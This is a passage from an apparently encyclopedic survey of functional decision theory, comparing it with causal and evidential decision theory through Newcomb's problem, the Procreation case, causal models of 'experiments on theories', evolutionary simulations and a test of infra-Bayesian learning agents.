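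Yudkowsky and Soares think that similar problems are common even where nobody makes a forecast. In one example, ten people can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each will receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. If they all follow CDT and know this about each other, each votes only if she already expects the other nine to. Ten functional decision theorists who know that they reason alike will all vote, and each will gain $999,000. Real voters rarely know this much about each other, so the example applies better to groups of similar machines than to elections.

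FDT can also recommend two-boxing in the original Newcomb problem. Suppose the agent knows, as she faces the boxes, that she will meet the demon tomorrow. The output of her decision function affects what she gets on both days. One-boxing gets her $1,000,000 today and $1,000 tomorrow, and two-boxing gets her $1,000 today and $1,001,000 tomorrow. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more in total, so FDT recommends it. If she had no reason to expect the demon, she would one-box and get $1,000,000 less from it than if she had two-boxed.

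### Procreation

Schwarz also counts Procreation, the case of the man deciding whether to have children, against FDT. The man's father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If the son follows FDT too, he has children and is miserable, whereas if he follows CDT, he stays childless and has a much better life.

This comparison has the same flaw as the game with the copy. Both sons have a father who followed FDT, so only the FDT son's choice is tied to his father's. Defenders of FDT can repair the example by giving each son a father who followed his son's theory. The causal decision theorist's father would then have preferred to stay childless too, so the causal decision theorist would probably not exist.

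Let never existing be worth 0, a miserable life 1 and a happy one 10, and suppose that one in twenty of the men who choose to stay childless has a child by accident. The sons who follow FDT then get 1 on average. The possible sons who follow CDT get only about 0.5, because nineteen out of twenty never exist. (If accidents were common enough, FDT would recommend staying childless too.)

In the repaired comparison, functional decision theorists do better on average, but only if the average includes people who were never born. Among people who exist, the few causal decision theorists are nearly all happy and the functional decision theorists are all miserable. Schwarz could accept these figures and reply that someone who is already alive has no reason to care about the people who were never born.

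### Experiments on acts and on theories

Greene proposes that decision theorists use thought experiments to compare theories as pharmacologists compare drugs, by varying one thing and working out its average effect. In Newcomb's problem, they could vary either of two things. If they vary the act and hold fixed everything it doesn't cause, people who take both boxes get $1,000 more. If they instead vary which theory people follow, and do so before the predictor studies them, those whose theory recommends taking one box usually get $1 million. Greene thinks one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about which of these experiments shows what is rational.

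The results are the same when the boxes are transparent. In the smoking lesion case, neither a person's act nor her theory affects the lesion, so smoking does better in both experiments. A theory that does well when we vary theories must therefore recommend taking one box and smoking, as FDT does.

Sjölander's causal model, published in June 2026, makes the experiment on theories precise. A policymaker could impose one decision theory on a whole population, perhaps through education, and wants average utility to be as high as possible. Let *x* be the sum in the clear box and *z* the sum that the opaque box may hold. The average payoff under a theory is

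x × P(people take both boxes) + z × P(the predictor expects one box).

Under CDT everyone takes both boxes, and under EDT everyone takes one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT would raise the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing. The average payoff under CDT is then higher than under EDT by

x − z × Δ.

So CDT does better only if Δ is less than x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual sums. If the predictor looks only at people's age, sex and education, imposing a theory on them does not change his forecasts. Δ is then 0, and CDT is $1,000 ahead. If he looks at things that the theory may affect, such as eye movements or brain activity, Δ could be as high as 1, which would put EDT $999,000 ahead.

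Sjölander also proves that CDT does at least as well on this measure as any other theory that has everyone make the same choice, provided that people's beliefs are correct and the theory affects their utility only through their acts. The second condition can fail in Newcomb's problem, because the theory may also affect the forecast.

The comparison between CDT and EDT extends to any theory that prescribes one fixed act for everyone, as long as the predictor treats theories that prescribe the same act alike. FDT therefore scores the same as EDT when it recommends one box and the same as CDT when it recommends both. Since it usually recommends both boxes against a predictor who knows only age, sex and education, it should do well at either extreme. (A theory that tells people to randomise might do better still.)

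But the model treats a person's theory as a *cause* of the forecast. Suppose the predictor worked out a century ago what FDT recommends and filled the boxes accordingly. Nothing a policymaker does now can change that forecast, so Δ is 0 and CDT scores higher. Greene accepts a similar limit. If the forecast came before the agent was born, her theory could not have affected it, and an experiment that let the forecast vary would not test her rationality but whatever produced her. FDT still recommends taking one box in this case, so neither Greene's experiments nor Sjölander's measure supports everything FDT recommends.

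### Simulated populations

In *Rationality and Success*, Greene predicts that, given enough time and variety in their surroundings, people will move towards decision rules that bring good results. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* describes computer simulations in which decision theories compete over successive generations. In each generation, agents play a game many times. The program then copies 1% of the agents, with high scorers more likely to be copied, removes 1%, with low scorers more likely to be removed, and reassigns 0.1% to a random type.

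The first game is a prisoner's dilemma among 10,000 agents. A third always defect, as causal decision theorists would, a third always cooperate, and a third follow FDT. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 7 and mutual defection 4, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator 1. Each agent receives a signal about the other's type, which is right 90% of the time. The FDT agents cooperate if the signal indicates another FDT agent, and otherwise defect. In the first generation, their expected average payoff is 6.8, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators. The FDT agents later took over the population.

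The functional decision theorists took over only if the signal was right at least about 65% of the time. When it was right 60% of the time or less, FDT recommended defecting against everyone, so its followers did no better than the defectors. When the defectors began with a large majority, the functional decision theorists took over only with the help of random mutations. The simulation had no agents who could imitate the FDT signal and then defect, so it didn't test how well FDT would resist impostors. As in Gauthier's comparison of dispositions, the result depends on how well agents can recognise each other.

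The second game is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. With a 99% accurate predictor and prizes of 10,000 and 1,000, FDT spread so fast that it dominated within 200 generations even when everyone started out following CDT. The study also includes six runs with random prizes and an accuracy somewhere between 50% and 100%, and FDT quickly took over in three of them. If H is the larger prize, L the smaller and *p* the accuracy, FDT recommends leaving the smaller prize only when

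(2p − 1) × H > p × L.

Otherwise its followers take both boxes and do exactly as well as causal decision theorists.

In the third game, everyone tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100. Some agents guess at random. FDT agents assume that other FDT agents will make the same guess as they do, while CDT agents leave each other out of their calculations. With equal numbers of each type, FDT agents guess 21.05, which is the right answer, and CDT agents guess 23.68. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. This is weak evidence against CDT, because CDT doesn't tell anyone to ignore what similar people will do. A causal decision theorist can predict the guesses of other causal decision theorists and still think that her own guess has no effect on theirs. The study concedes that its version of CDT is rather shallow.

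### A learning agent and an imperfect predictor

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested infra-Bayesian agents on Newcomb's problem. An agent of this kind can consider a set of possible models of the world without assigning them probabilities, and it chooses the policy with the best worst case. Aryal and colleagues put $1 in the clear box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one, and varied the predictor's accuracy from 50% to 100%. The predictor responds to the agent's policy, which may include randomising.

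If the accuracy is α, switching from always two-boxing to always one-boxing raises the chance of a full box by 2α − 1 and costs $1. The switch is worth making if

$10 × (2α − 1) > $1,

which means an accuracy above 0.55. Averaged over 1,000 rounds at each accuracy, the agent took both boxes below this point and one box above it, and earned the highest possible average. The threshold matches Sjölander's, since 2α − 1 plays the part of Δ and the ratio of the two sums is 0.1.

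Although this agent is able to learn, it had nothing to learn in this test, because Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the prediction depends on the agent's policy. The experiment confirms that a program which takes this dependence into account can calculate the best policy. It doesn't show that an agent could discover the dependence for itself, the problem Yudkowsky and Soares leave open. The result also doesn't favour FDT over EDT, since both recommend one-boxing here.

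### Does success show which act is rational?

Most causal decision theorists could accept all these results. In the simulations with transparent boxes, the forecast depends on each agent's type, so the scores show that agents do better by being one-boxers when predictors can identify their type. A causal decision theorist who takes a pill to become a one-boxer before the forecast already believes this, but she denies that it follows that she should take only one box once the boxes are in front of her.

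Greene needs an argument that a theory's success makes the acts it recommends rational, and starts from the thought that rationality should not be a handicap. An agent may do badly because she has false beliefs, limited abilities or bad luck, but once we remove these differences, the most rational agents should tend to do best.

Greene also takes inspiration from Thomas Schelling, who thought theorists should look for rules that work before looking for axioms that justify them. Schelling asked people to name "heads" or "tails" and told them they would win a prize if a partner in another room named the same one. According to standard game theory, they should pick at random, which wins half the time. In practice, a large majority say "heads", so they win more often.

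In Schelling's example, someone who expects her partner to say "heads" has an ordinary causal reason to say it too, so the example does not show that a rational act can have worse effects than its alternative. CDT needs an extra fact about what people tend to say, but not a new account of what makes an act rational. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a causal decision theorist can know everything about what people tend to do and still find that two-boxing pays $1,000 more.

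The appeal to luck doesn't settle the matter either. A two-boxer can say that finding an empty box is a disadvantage that a fair comparison should remove. If we give both agents the same box, full or empty, the two-boxer does better. Greene counts the empty box as a result of the two-boxer's theory, so removing it would hide one of the theory's effects. They disagree about what to hold fixed, just as they did about the original choice. A measure of success that holds the forecast fixed will favour CDT for that reason alone.

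This also means that CDT's better results on the first measure don't prove that it is correct. They show that paying the blackmailer or taking the extra $1,000 has better effects once the agent knows her situation, which functional decision theorists don't deny. Parfit's threat-ignorer must let himself be blown up if we judge acts by the success of the theory behind them, because ignoring threats was the best policy. But if we judge acts only by their effects, the traveller in the desert must refuse to pay the driver once she reaches the city, even though a driver who foresees this will leave her to die.
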